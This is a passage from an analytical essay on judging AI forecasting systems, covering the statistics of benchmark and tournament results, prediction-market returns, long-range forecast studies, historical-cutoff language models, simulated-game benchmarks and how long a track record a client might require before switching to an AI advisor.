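Tested alone, Cassi had a p-value of 0.004 and the superforecasters had 0.017. Dominus argues that both deserve a separate test because other people had named them before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, since the benchmark's designers chose them as the human standard before seeing any results. It is less convincing for Cassi, which attracted attention because it had already done well on much of the same data. Dominus counts 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market. If none of them had an edge and their results were independent, the chance that the best one would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower would still be about 30%.

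*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) appears to contradict this analysis. Its AI agent searches the web while keeping a running probability and a summary of the evidence. On 400 past ForecastBench questions, the agent significantly outperformed the "crowd+empirical-prior" baseline, which uses the market price on market questions and historical frequencies on data questions.

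| Type of question | Baseline's Brier Index | Agent's gain | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 81.5 | 2.3 | No |
| Data | 58.3 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Overall | 69.9 | 3.4 | Yes |

The agent's significant gain came on the data questions, which had no crowd forecast for comparison. On market questions, it scored 0.1 points worse than the market price on one date and 5.1 points better on the other, with 100 questions each time. The agent could look up current data and improve on a historical frequency, but it did not demonstrably improve on the market, so Murphy's result is compatible with Dominus's.

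It was also a backtest. Murphy chose models whose training cutoffs came before the questions and filtered the search results by date, but a second model still flagged later information in 1.5% of them. The significance tests do not correct for the number of comparisons.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct comparison in which a team of its best human forecasters, called Pros, and a team of the best AI bots forecast the same future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's average score relative to the Pros, where a negative number means the Pros did better.

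| Season | Bots' score relative to Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer difference had a p-value of 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. A true gap of up to about 6 points in either direction could therefore have gone undetected that season, but a gap like those of early 2025 would have been obvious. The results are good evidence that the bots have nearly caught up, but they don't show who is ahead.

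The top individual forecasters were still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, although Pros had taken nine of the top ten places the season before. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.1 points behind the Pros, so a client who picked a bot at random couldn't expect the accuracy of the best ten.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a separate contest open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026, an AI won it for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

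Liang's win is weak evidence that his bot is the best forecaster in the contest, because the winner of a large tournament is often a good forecaster who was also lucky, as in Aldous's simulations. The ranking was still changing near the end. Bots were in first, fourth and fifth place on 20 August (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*), so a bot moved up to second in the last two weeks. Preseen, a forecasting startup that de Neufville works with, came third in the spring Cup but missed the top five in the summer.

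Three AIs in the top five are stronger evidence of skill than one AI in first place. If AIs made up a tenth of the serious entrants and were no better than the human entrants, the chance of three or more in the top five would be about 1%. If they made up a quarter, it would be about 10%. Both figures assume that each entrant's luck is independent, but AIs may use the same models and news, so one event that favours their shared view could lift several of them at once.

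The scoring may also have helped the AI forecasters. The Cup gives the most points to those who stay closest to the right answer for longest, so it rewards answering every question early and updating quickly. A bot can do this for every question, but most people don't have the time. Frequent updating is useful to a client who needs constant updates, but it doesn't show better judgment on a given day. The human entrants were also not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

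Liang's bot was leading another Metaculus competition for AIs when the Hindustan Times article appeared. If the two contests used different questions, this lead is better evidence of skill than the Cup win, because Liang had already built the bot and nobody could have singled out its Cup win to fit the new results.

### From $35 to $1.94 million

The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as co-founder Theo Summer and says he used AI tools. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) retells a founder's account of what appears to be the same profit, but in this version the AI itself made the money. The total return can't show how much Summer contributed by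 choosing the bets and their sizes.

His money grew about 55,000-fold. If prices were fair and there were no fees, a trader without skill would have at most a one in 55,000 chance of doing this, by the same inequality that limits a fund manager's chance of a lucky record. Such a trader would have to keep betting everything to get near that limit. For example, betting everything at even odds and winning sixteen times in a row would multiply his money by 65,536.

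The account came to public attention because of its return, so we also need to know how many other traders gambled in the same way. Among 1,000 unskilled traders, the chance that at least one would get so far by luck is at most about 2%, while among two million, up to 36 could be expected to succeed. The number who gambled this way is unknown and probably much smaller than the number of accounts, since few people repeatedly stake all their money. But someone who loses $35 can easily start again, and nobody reports the failed attempts.

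Skill could also produce such a return. A trader who uses Kelly betting and has a 55% chance of winning each even-odds bet would typically need about 2,200 bets to earn it, or ten a day for seven months. With a 60% chance, about 540 would be enough. These estimates leave out fees and the difficulty of placing large bets without moving the price.

A list of Summer's individual bets would help distinguish these explanations. If he made 2,000 unrelated bets at 50 cents and won 55% of them, his t-statistic would be about 4.5. About one in 250,000 equally active traders would do that well by luck, and few markets have that many traders. If most of the growth came from a dozen large bets, his record would be much weaker evidence of skill, even with the same profit.

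Smaller profits can be just as hard to interpret. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, gained 6% on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio between June and September 2026. If it had spread the money equally over 100 unrelated bets at even odds, luck alone would typically move the total by about 10%. Alexander also heard from a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to be unaffected by the market's movements. He accepts that this could be luck but believes the founder, partly because of similar results on prediction markets. A founder whose bot had lost money would have had less reason to tell him.

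## What short-range accuracy says about long-range judgment

Some AI forecasters now appear to be as accurate as superforecasters, but the evidence comes mostly from questions that resolve within weeks or months. The evidence for superforecasters' skill is also mostly short-range, since most of the Good Judgment Project's questions had horizons of one to six months. A client who wants advice about 2036 needs to know whether skill on such questions carries over to questions that take years to resolve.

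### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

The best evidence about people comes from a small study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who later co-led the Good Judgment Project. He asked 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997 for probabilities over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last 25-year period ended in 2022.

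Both groups judged how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 possible secessions and border changes were. Four forecasters in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine in the 1997 group specialised in border conflicts. The table gives average Brier scores. The base-rate rows show the score for a forecast that used the true frequency of change as the probability for every case, though nobody could have known that frequency beforehand.

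| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: generalists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: generalists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The nuclear specialists beat the generalists. When a country became a declared nuclear power within 25 years, the specialists had given it a 72% chance on average and the generalists 52%. In forecasts about borders, the specialists had no advantage over any period, and errors grew about 2.5 times as fast as in forecasts about nuclear weapons.

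The specialists who were ahead at five years were still ahead at 25, and those without an early lead never gained one. We would expect this if short-range skill carries over, but the evidence covers only two topics.

The 25-year scores also depend on very few events. Only three listed countries became declared nuclear powers: India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Each forecast covers everything up to its end date, so Pakistan's nuclear test counted towards the 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts from 1997. Extending the period from 10 years to 25 added only one positive outcome, North Korea on the 1988 list, so the 25-year result partly repeats the 10-year one. The statistical test of the specialists' lead (p < 0.001) used 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and period. These are far from independent, so the true p-value must be larger.

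Errors grew partly because more countries had changed by year 25, which made the base-rate forecast worse as well. But both groups' advantage over the base rate also shrank with time. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at five years but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists' error was two-thirds lower than the base rate's at ten years and one-half lower at 25.

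The specialists' opinions may have happened to suit the period. Tetlock and colleagues tested this by rescoring the forecasts against histories that did not happen. If Iran had become a nuclear power, the specialists' lead would have been slightly larger. In 1997 the specialists gave a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, compared with the generalists' 13%. If one had occurred in that time, the generalists would have been ahead, with an average score of 0.73 for their 10- and 25-year forecasts against the specialists' 0.85 (lower is better). As with the fund that hides a rare loss, a record in which the disaster never happens favours whoever thought it least likely.

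The two groups gave similar probabilities of nuclear war over longer periods. The specialists estimated 29% over 50 years and 40% over 100, and the generalists estimated 30% and 42%. Choosing the group with the better record would have made little difference to the estimate a client received.

Tetlock had chosen slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a chance. He and his colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The study shows that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, but a client can't infer from it how often this is possible.

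### Why older forecasts are hard to score

Many people published long-range forecasts in the 1960s and 1970s. Luke Muehlhauser tried to check them for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes long-term grants, but he reports in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that he could learn little from them.

Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that about 232 million Americans would be 14 or older in 2000, but the two sources for the true figure disagreed substantially, and one counted people from age 15.

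Most of the forecasters also gave no probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. The old studies usually didn't include a benchmark, such as a trend line or a poll of educated people from the same year. Without one, readers can't tell whether a correct forecast was difficult.

The forecasters often had little reason to be accurate, because nobody had a definite plan to check their answers. Muehlhauser found that the people who ran or funded even the best-known studies had apparently never scored the forecasts. When one method did better than another, researchers could rarely say why, since they had not assigned methods to forecasters at random.

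Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of at least 400 long-range forecasts, and its results had some of the same problems. Without a systematic record, optimists cite old predictions that came true and pessimists cite famous failures. Both are picking examples from thousands of forecasts after seeing the results.

Tetlock's study avoids most of these faults, but it may still be a poor guide to a client's own questions. Tetlock worded his questions carefully so that anyone could score them, whereas Muehlhauser says his colleagues at Open Philanthropy write most of their forecasts quickly and imprecisely, often about events with no clear base rate. However, many of these colleagues have had training that Tetlock's forecasters probably lacked.

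### Different causes over longer periods

Next month's oil price depends mostly on today's price, so a forecaster can do well by checking market prices. The price in 2036 depends much more on how many people drive electric cars and which new oil fields open. Someone who is excellent at forecasting next month's price may know little about what will determine the price in 2036.

Much of AI forecasters' advantage comes from reading quickly. De Neufville, who works with the startup Preseen, says that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. This kind of research helps most when somebody has already published part of the answer, and few documents from 2026 contain part of the answer to a question about 2036.

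How much short-range skill tells us about long-range skill depends on the correlation between them across forecasters. Suppose a forecaster's short-range skill is two standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.5, the best estimate of her long-range skill is one standard deviation above average. If it is 0.1, the best estimate is 0.2 standard deviations above average. Another 10,000 short-range questions would measure her short-range skill more precisely, but estimating the correlation requires long-range results from many forecasters. With 34 forecasters, the standard error of the correlation would be about 0.17 even if we knew each person's skill exactly.

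Forecasters also have to adjust their probabilities for the length of the period. If an event has a constant 10% chance of happening in any five years, its chance over 25 years is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters gave higher probabilities for longer periods, but usually raised them by less than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to the formula. An AI system can do this arithmetic easily, but it still has to judge whether the risk will stay constant for 25 years.

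### Underestimates of AI progress

Long-range questions also tend to share causes. Over a month, a Kenyan election and a Brazilian harvest are mostly unrelated, but over ten years one war, pandemic or new technology can affect both. The effective sample size of a long-range record may therefore be much smaller than the number of questions in it.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and subject experts, about risks to humanity and nearer-term events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, and the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all subjects, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. But participants, especially the superforecasters, underestimated AI progress, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes. Language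 models scored much higher than expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the famous mathematics problems known as the Millennium Problems that year. One explanation is that good forecasters usually start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly, which works badly when change is accelerating.

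Some experts think instead that the forecasters had one piece of bad luck. Suppose they gave a 5% chance to each of ten AI milestones, and AI systems reached all ten. If the milestones were independent, the chance of this would be about one in ten trillion, and the forecasts would clearly be wrong. If all ten depended only on whether AI progress sped up overall, the chance would be one in twenty. On this reading, the forecasters' method may be sound, and their future forecasts should be as likely to be too high as too low.

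Repeated misses in different years are harder to explain this way. A forecaster in 2025 knows that she underestimated AI progress in 2024 and can adjust. If her errors were equally likely to go in either direction each year, the chance of four underestimates in a row would be one in 16. Such a run would be some evidence of a faulty method, but we are looking at AI partly because forecasts about it failed. Among 20 unrelated fields, about one would show four straight underestimates by chance.

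Long-range forecasts about AI are even harder to judge. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* estimated when developers would have enough computing power for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and its estimate centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the report's assumptions held up but that its date now looks about twenty years too late. That judgment rests mainly on newer forecasts, because there is no agreed arrival date to score the report against.

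Longer-range forecasts of AI's effects have no comparable track record. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI do not come from a validated model or method. It objects only to such estimates and calls quantified forecasts in general a good thing.

An advisor who misjudges AI progress could be wrong about jobs, energy demand, medicine and defence at the same time. Clients can't easily correct for this by telling an AI forecaster to assume faster progress. Experts at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that the system then raises all its AI-related estimates without working out the consequences.

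### Forecasting what a decision will change

Clients usually want to know what will happen if they do one thing instead of another. A government deciding whether to build a port, for example, could ask an advisor for two conditional forecasts: the chance that trade doubles in ten years if the government builds the port, and the chance if it does not.

Even perfectly accurate answers can mislead. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the region is heading for a boom. In a boom, trade has a 70% chance of doubling, and otherwise it has a 20% chance, with or without the port. The government can partly see the boom coming, so it builds in 80% of booms and only 20% of other cases. The correct conditional forecasts are then

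if the government builds: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

if it does not build: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 20% = 30%

The port seems to double the chance of success, although it has no effect. A causal forecast would compare the two choices with everything else the same, and would show no difference. The forecaster can get closer to this by forecasting separately for a boom and for no boom. Astral Codex Ten suggests that AI systems could do this for many factors at once. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but not for a program. At least one company tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The result will still mislead if the forecaster leaves out an important factor.

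A track record can't easily reveal such mistakes. If the government builds the port, nobody will see how much trade there would have been without it. Over a career, an advisor's clients can score only her forecasts for the options they chose, though her advice depended on how those forecasts compared with her forecasts for the options they rejected.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier test, AI systems did worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Astral Codex Ten interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The forecasting startup Cassi, however, is confident in its own system's conditional forecasts and already sells them to institutions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461*, but those sales are not evidence that the forecasts are accurate.

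### Models trained only on old text

Researchers could test an AI system's 25-year forecasts without waiting if they had a system trained on nothing from the past 25 years. Telling a current model to answer as if it lacked that information does not work reliably. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that the later information still affects the model's answers, especially when its link to the question is indirect.

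A cleaner method is to train a new model only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers have built several:

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| Families with yearly cutoffs | each year from 2000 to 2024 | up to 4 billion | about 100 billion tokens per year |

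Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts in training, and tokens are words or pieces of words. The Ranke-4B dates come from a project summary on daily.dev. Most of the other figures come from *A Language Model from 1913* by Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), who built TypewriterLM.

A researcher could ask the 1929 model for probabilities of events in 1930, 1934, 1939 and 1954, then score the answers against history. Repeating this with other starting dates would show how quickly accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, and whether the models that do best over one year also do best over ten. Luo and colleagues have so far run simpler tests of how low a probability the models assign to later events and whether the models already contain information about them.

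Later information can still get into the training text. Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to volumes of long-running series. Library catalogues can list such a volume under the year the series began, so it passes a filter for books published by 1913. Talkie-1930 also showed later knowledge when it correctly named the US president of 1936. Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they often use a current AI's answers as examples. Luo and colleagues avoided this by taking the example answers from old documents, although a current AI wrote some of the questions.

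The measured leaks are small, but this is partly because the models can reproduce little of their training text, including whatever leaked into it. One version of TypewriterLM correctly described and dated 0.1% of events from after 1913. Its score was only 6.2% for events from before 1913, which its training text was supposed to cover.

The researcher can also leak information through the choice of questions. Someone who knows history is likely to ask the 1913 model about a European war or the fall of the Russian monarchy, and a model could score well by learning that the dramatic events in the test usually happened. Taking questions from newspapers of the time, or asking about every country in a fixed list, would reduce the problem.

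Historical models let us score long-range forecasts without waiting for the outcomes, but they don't increase the number of separate historical periods we can test. Among the yearly families, the only two complete ten-year forecast periods that don't overlap are those starting in 2000 and 2010. The long-range scores of the Ranke-4B models with cutoffs in 1929, 1933 and 1939 would all depend heavily on the same event, the Second World War.

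The largest obstacle is that these models are weak. On a set of difficult school science questions, TypewriterLM got 27.9% right, where guessing would get about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model, got 51.6%. Some of the gap may come from the modern English of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of another test in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which still left Qwen3-4B well ahead. On *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, recent reasoning models scored above 90% on the knowledge and fill-in-the-blank questions, while Talkie-1930 struggled even with the fill-in-the-blank ones.

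A frontier model might forecast well over 25 years even if a weak historical model does badly. The weak model may also have no skill over one year, in which case the test can't show whether skill declines over longer periods. Good 25-year forecasts from the weak model would be more informative, but the questions might just have been easy.

Larger historical models would let researchers check whether accuracy lasts further into the future as models grow, although applying that trend to a frontier model would itself be a forecast. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026), Malamud, Kelly and colleagues trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens and substantially narrowed the gap with models trained on unrestricted text. Early cutoffs allow the longest tests, but people had published much less text by 1913 than by 2015.

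### Replaying a simulated world

Researchers can test current frontier models on long-range forecasting by asking them to predict events in a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations found cities, develop technology and fight wars. The forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as how many cities a civilization will have. The program then plays the rest of the game and scores the answers immediately.

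The models' forecasts were less accurate for distant turns. Across nine models, the average Brier score on yes-or-no questions was 0.205 for 30 turns ahead, 0.287 for 150 turns and 0.264 for 210. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the models' average at the two longer ranges. The models made almost no mistakes on questions about turn 60 itself, so the errors did not come simply from misreading the reports.

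Lee and colleagues also compared 30 models' scores in the game with their scores on ForecastBench's real-world data questions. The table gives the rank correlations.

| Turns ahead in the game | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with real-world accuracy | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Accuracy on real questions predicted accuracy well at 30 turns ahead but poorly at 150. We would expect this if short-range skill carries over only partly. But with 30 models, each correlation has a standard error of almost 0.2, so the rise in correlation after 150 turns may be noise, and even the fall before it is uncertain.

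The models also underestimated the chance of bad outcomes. Lee and colleagues report that in a companion study, *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), models estimated the amount of money that a civilization had only a 10% chance of falling below. For the most distant turns, about half of the civilizations fell below that estimate. A short test would have missed most of this overconfidence.

By reloading a saved game, a researcher can see how both sides of a decision turn out. Lee and colleagues changed one civilization's government to a republic in one copy of the game and gave it 500 extra gold in another, then let each copy run. When told about the change, all nine models forecast more accurately on average than if they had ignored it. Their forecasts could still be very inaccurate, and in one pilot Claude Opus 4.5 had a Brier score of 0.169 on ordinary forecasts and 0.360 on forecasts about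 the switch to a republic.

A proposed extension would remove most of the luck from scoring by replaying the same position many times with different random events and counting how often each outcome occurs. After 1,000 replays, the frequency of an event with even odds has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A single question would then be enough to detect a forecast that is off by 10 points, whereas ordinary scoring would need about 400 such questions to detect errors of that size.

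The games are newly generated, so a model's training data cannot include their outcomes, but it may include Freeciv's rules and years of advice from players. A good score could therefore reflect knowledge of Freeciv instead of a general ability to think ahead. The benchmark's 4,655 yes-or-no questions also come from only 11 games, and one war can decide many answers in the same game. Adding more games would easily fix that problem, but it would not show how the models compare with people. In a pilot with ten participants, the average human forecast did no better than assigning equal probability to each possible answer.

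Lee and colleagues warn that skill in Freeciv may not transfer to a world with adaptive, human-like opponents. The game's civilizations follow programmed rules, and its list of possible inventions is complete before the first turn, while someone forecasting the world of 2036 has no complete list of what could be invented by then.

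## Setting the record to require of an AI advisor

Suppose a foundation makes grants to health projects that take five years to succeed or fail. A panel of human experts estimates each proposal's chance of success, and the foundation funds the ones that look worth their cost. A company now offers an AI system to make these estimates instead, and the foundation has to decide what record to require before it switches. The figures in this example are illustrative, and a real client would need to use its own.

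### The smallest edge worth having

The system has to be better than the panel by enough to cover the cost of switching. The panel probably has no long record either, so the foundation should score both on the same proposals, along with a simple benchmark such as the share of past projects that succeeded. The foundation will learn the outcomes of only the projects it funds, so it should also fund a small random sample of the proposals on which the system and the panel disagree.

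To estimate the dollar value of accuracy, suppose a successful project is worth $2 million to the foundation, and the costs of proposals are spread evenly between zero and $2 million. A project with a 60% chance of success is worth funding at any cost up to $1.2 million. If the panel estimates the chance at 50%, the foundation will wrongly turn the project down when it costs between $1 million and $1.2 million. One proposal in ten falls in that range, and turning it down loses $100,000 on average, so the panel's error costs an average of $10,000 per proposal.

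An error of 20 points would cost four times as much, because it affects twice as many proposals and the loss on each is twice as large. The cost rises with the square of the error, as the Brier penalty does, so a gap of 0.01 in Brier score costs $10,000 per proposal.

The forecasts themselves may be cheap (Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast about the year 2040), but the panel also interviews applicants and explains its decisions. If replacing the panel would cost the foundation an extra $10,000 per proposal, the smallest edge worth having is 0.01. If switching saved money, the foundation could accept a system slightly worse than the panel, but the foundation would still need a record long enough to rule out a much worse one.

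### From an edge to a number of years

Suppose the system's forecasts typically differ from the panel's by 10 points. By the formula for comparing two forecasters, a true gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors after

(2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.01)² = 400 independent questions

This gives an even chance of detecting the gap, and an 80% chance takes about 780 questions. Passing would show that the system is better than the panel, but not by enough to justify switching. With 400 questions, the system would need a true lead of 0.02 to have an even chance of showing a lead above 0.01.

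The foundation writes 1,000 five-year questions about its own projects and similar ones. If the score gaps have a correlation of 0.02, these count as about 48 independent questions. With rounds that do not overlap, the wait is

400 ÷ 48 × 5 years ≈ 42 years

The table gives the wait for other correlations and horizons, with 1,000 questions in each round.

| Correlation between score gaps | 3-month questions | 1-year questions | 5-year questions | 10-year questions |
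|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3 months | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.01 | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 22 years | 44 years |
| 0.02 | 2.1 years | 8.4 years | 42 years | 84 years |
| 0.1 | 10 years | 40 years | 202 years | 404 years |

The correlation probably rises with the horizon, so a client who moves from three-month questions to five-year ones may move down the table as well as across it. Starting a new round every year would produce results annually after the first five years, but consecutive rounds would overlap for four of their five years and so share much of their luck.

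A larger edge can be detected much sooner. Detecting a true lead of 0.03 takes only about 44 independent questions, so a single five-year round has an even chance of finding it. The same round could also detect a system that is 0.03 worse than the panel.

### When the model changes

A record this long would outlast many models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of language models' capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen other models had taken the lead by June 2026, and their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about 37 times during one five-year round. Epoch AI counts any increase, however small, as a new lead, and says several leads would have lasted moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

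The foundation could keep the model it tested for as long as the supplier offers it, even if another model overtakes it on the leaderboard, because losing first place does not make a model worse. But after five years, the foundation would have a record for a model that may be far behind the newest ones.

If it does upgrade, it can carry over part of the old record. Suppose an upgrade typically changes the system's Brier score by τ, for better or worse, and the old model answered n independent questions. As evidence about the new model, the old record is worth

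0.1² ÷ (0.1² ÷ n + τ²) questions

where 0.1 is again the typical difference between the system's forecasts and the panel's.

| Typical change in score | Value of a 400-question record | Most that any old record could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 345 questions | 2,500 questions |
| 0.005 | 200 questions | 400 questions |
| 0.01 | 80 questions | 100 questions |
| 0.02 | 24 questions | 25 questions |

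An AI advisor's track record becomes less informative about the current model with each upgrade. If each of 37 upgrades independently changed the score by about 0.005, the first model's 400-question record would be as informative about the last model as a record of about 11 questions answered by the last model itself.

The foundation can limit its uncertainty about τ on the day a new model comes out by giving the old and new models the same open questions. The change in expected Brier score is at most the typical difference between their forecasts times the sum of their typical errors. If the forecasts differ by 2 points and each model is typically wrong by 15 points, the limit is 0.02 × 0.30, or 0.006, and much of the old record still applies. If they differ by 10 points, the limit is 0.03, and the comparison alone gives little reason to rely on the old record. This check covers only questions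 like the ones compared, so two models that agree about vaccine trials may still disagree about a new kind of project.

The foundation could also judge the supplier's whole process, including how it chooses and tests new models, as an investor might judge a firm instead of one manager. The supplier's record then continues through every upgrade, provided the supplier saved each forecast when the system made it. That record is a good guide only if future upgrades resemble past ones.

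### Checking the record as it grows

The foundation will want to look at the results as they come in, but doing so raises the false positive rate of an ordinary test. Suppose it calculates a t-statistic after each of ten equal batches of questions and stops as soon as one exceeds 1.96 in either direction. If the system and the panel are equally good, the foundation has about a 19% chance of wrongly declaring one of them better, instead of 5%.

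The statistician Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that has no fixed end date. Suppose a benchmark gives every event a 50% chance and the system gives each a 60% chance. The likelihood ratio in the system's favour starts at 1, rises by 20% whenever an event happens, and falls by 20% whenever one does not. The foundation accepts the system if the ratio rises above an upper limit, rejects it if the ratio falls below a lower limit, and otherwise waits for the next outcome.

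The limits depend on the error rates that the foundation will accept. For a 5% chance of accepting a system when the benchmark is right and a 20% chance of rejecting one that is right, they are approximately

upper limit = 0.80 ÷ 0.05 = 16

lower limit = 0.20 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.21

The test takes about 95 questions on average if the system is right and about 66 if the benchmark is right. A test with a fixed number of questions and the same error rates needs about 150.

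The likelihood ratio equals the wealth of a Kelly bettor who starts with $1 and uses the system's forecasts to bet at the benchmark's odds. If the benchmark is right, Markov's inequality implies that the chance of having at least $20 on a date chosen in advance is at most one in twenty. Ville's inequality implies the same limit on the chance of ever reaching $20, so the foundation can check every day and stop whenever it likes.

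MacKay gives the growth rate of the money when the bettor knows the true chance p and stakes the best fraction of it:

growth per question = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) + ln 2

Dividing ln 20 by this rate gives the approximate average number of independent questions needed to reach $20.

| True chance, against a benchmark of 50% | Questions to reach $20 |
|---|---|
| 52% | 3,700 |
| 55% | 600 |
| 60% | 150 |
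| 70% | 36 |

A system that exaggerates its edge may never reach $20. If it gives a 60% chance when the true chance is 55%, a bettor who follows it stakes twice the best fraction of their money, and the money does not grow in the long run. MacKay mentions that bettors commonly protect themselves by staking only part of the recommended amount. At half the recommended stake, reaching $20 takes about 200 questions if the true chance is 60% and about 600 if it is 55%.

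*Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021) develops a version that works for any two forecasters by betting on the gap between their scores. It allows the gap to change over time. It tests whether one forecaster is better on average, because a test of whether one is *ever* better could favour a forecaster who does slightly better on Sundays and much worse on every other day.

Choe and Ramdas applied their method to the win probabilities that the website FiveThirtyEight and Las Vegas bookmakers gave for 25,165 baseball games between 2010 and 2019. The bookmakers were better, but it took about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons, to establish this. A test that can be stopped at any time requires a larger lead. With one of the simpler boundaries they describe, the lead has to reach at least about 3 standard errors instead of 2.

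Five-year questions remove much of the benefit. A bettor normally learns one result before placing the next bet, but here all 1,000 bets are open at once. Multiplying the results as if they were independent would invalidate the one-in-twenty guarantee. A safe alternative is to divide the money equally among the 1,000 questions and carry the total into the next round. If the true chance is 60% on every question, the money grows by at most about 20% a round on average, so reaching $20 takes at least 17 rounds, or 85 years.

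Sequential tests are more useful for short-term questions and as an alarm. The foundation can run a second bet that gains when the system does worse than the panel, and suspend the system if that bet reaches $5. A system as good as the panel would have at most a one-in-five chance of ever triggering this alarm, which may be acceptable if suspending it does little harm.

### More questions and replayed questions

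Writing thousands of good forecasting questions used to take a lot of work. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents that search the web to do it. The agents drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company forecasts, and automatic filters reduced them to 1,499. Other agents looked up the answers a few months later. An expert who checked 100 of these answers found four errors.

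Automation saves a great deal of labour, since checking all 1,499 questions at the expert's pace of 13 minutes each would have taken about 325 hours. But it doesn't shorten the wait for a five-year answer or make the questions independent. The set includes 121 questions about diplomacy in the Gaza war and 61 about Iran's nuclear programme. Bosse and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of questions on the same topic, and it rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. But questions with different wording and subjects can still depend on the same ceasefire.

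Testing an AI advisor on past questions avoids the wait for new ones to resolve. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines 1,568 finished Polymarket events with 18.8 million dated news articles. An AI agent answers the same question as of several past dates, and for each date it can search only the news published by then. A later model can take the same test, which helps when an advisor is upgraded and its earlier record may no longer apply.

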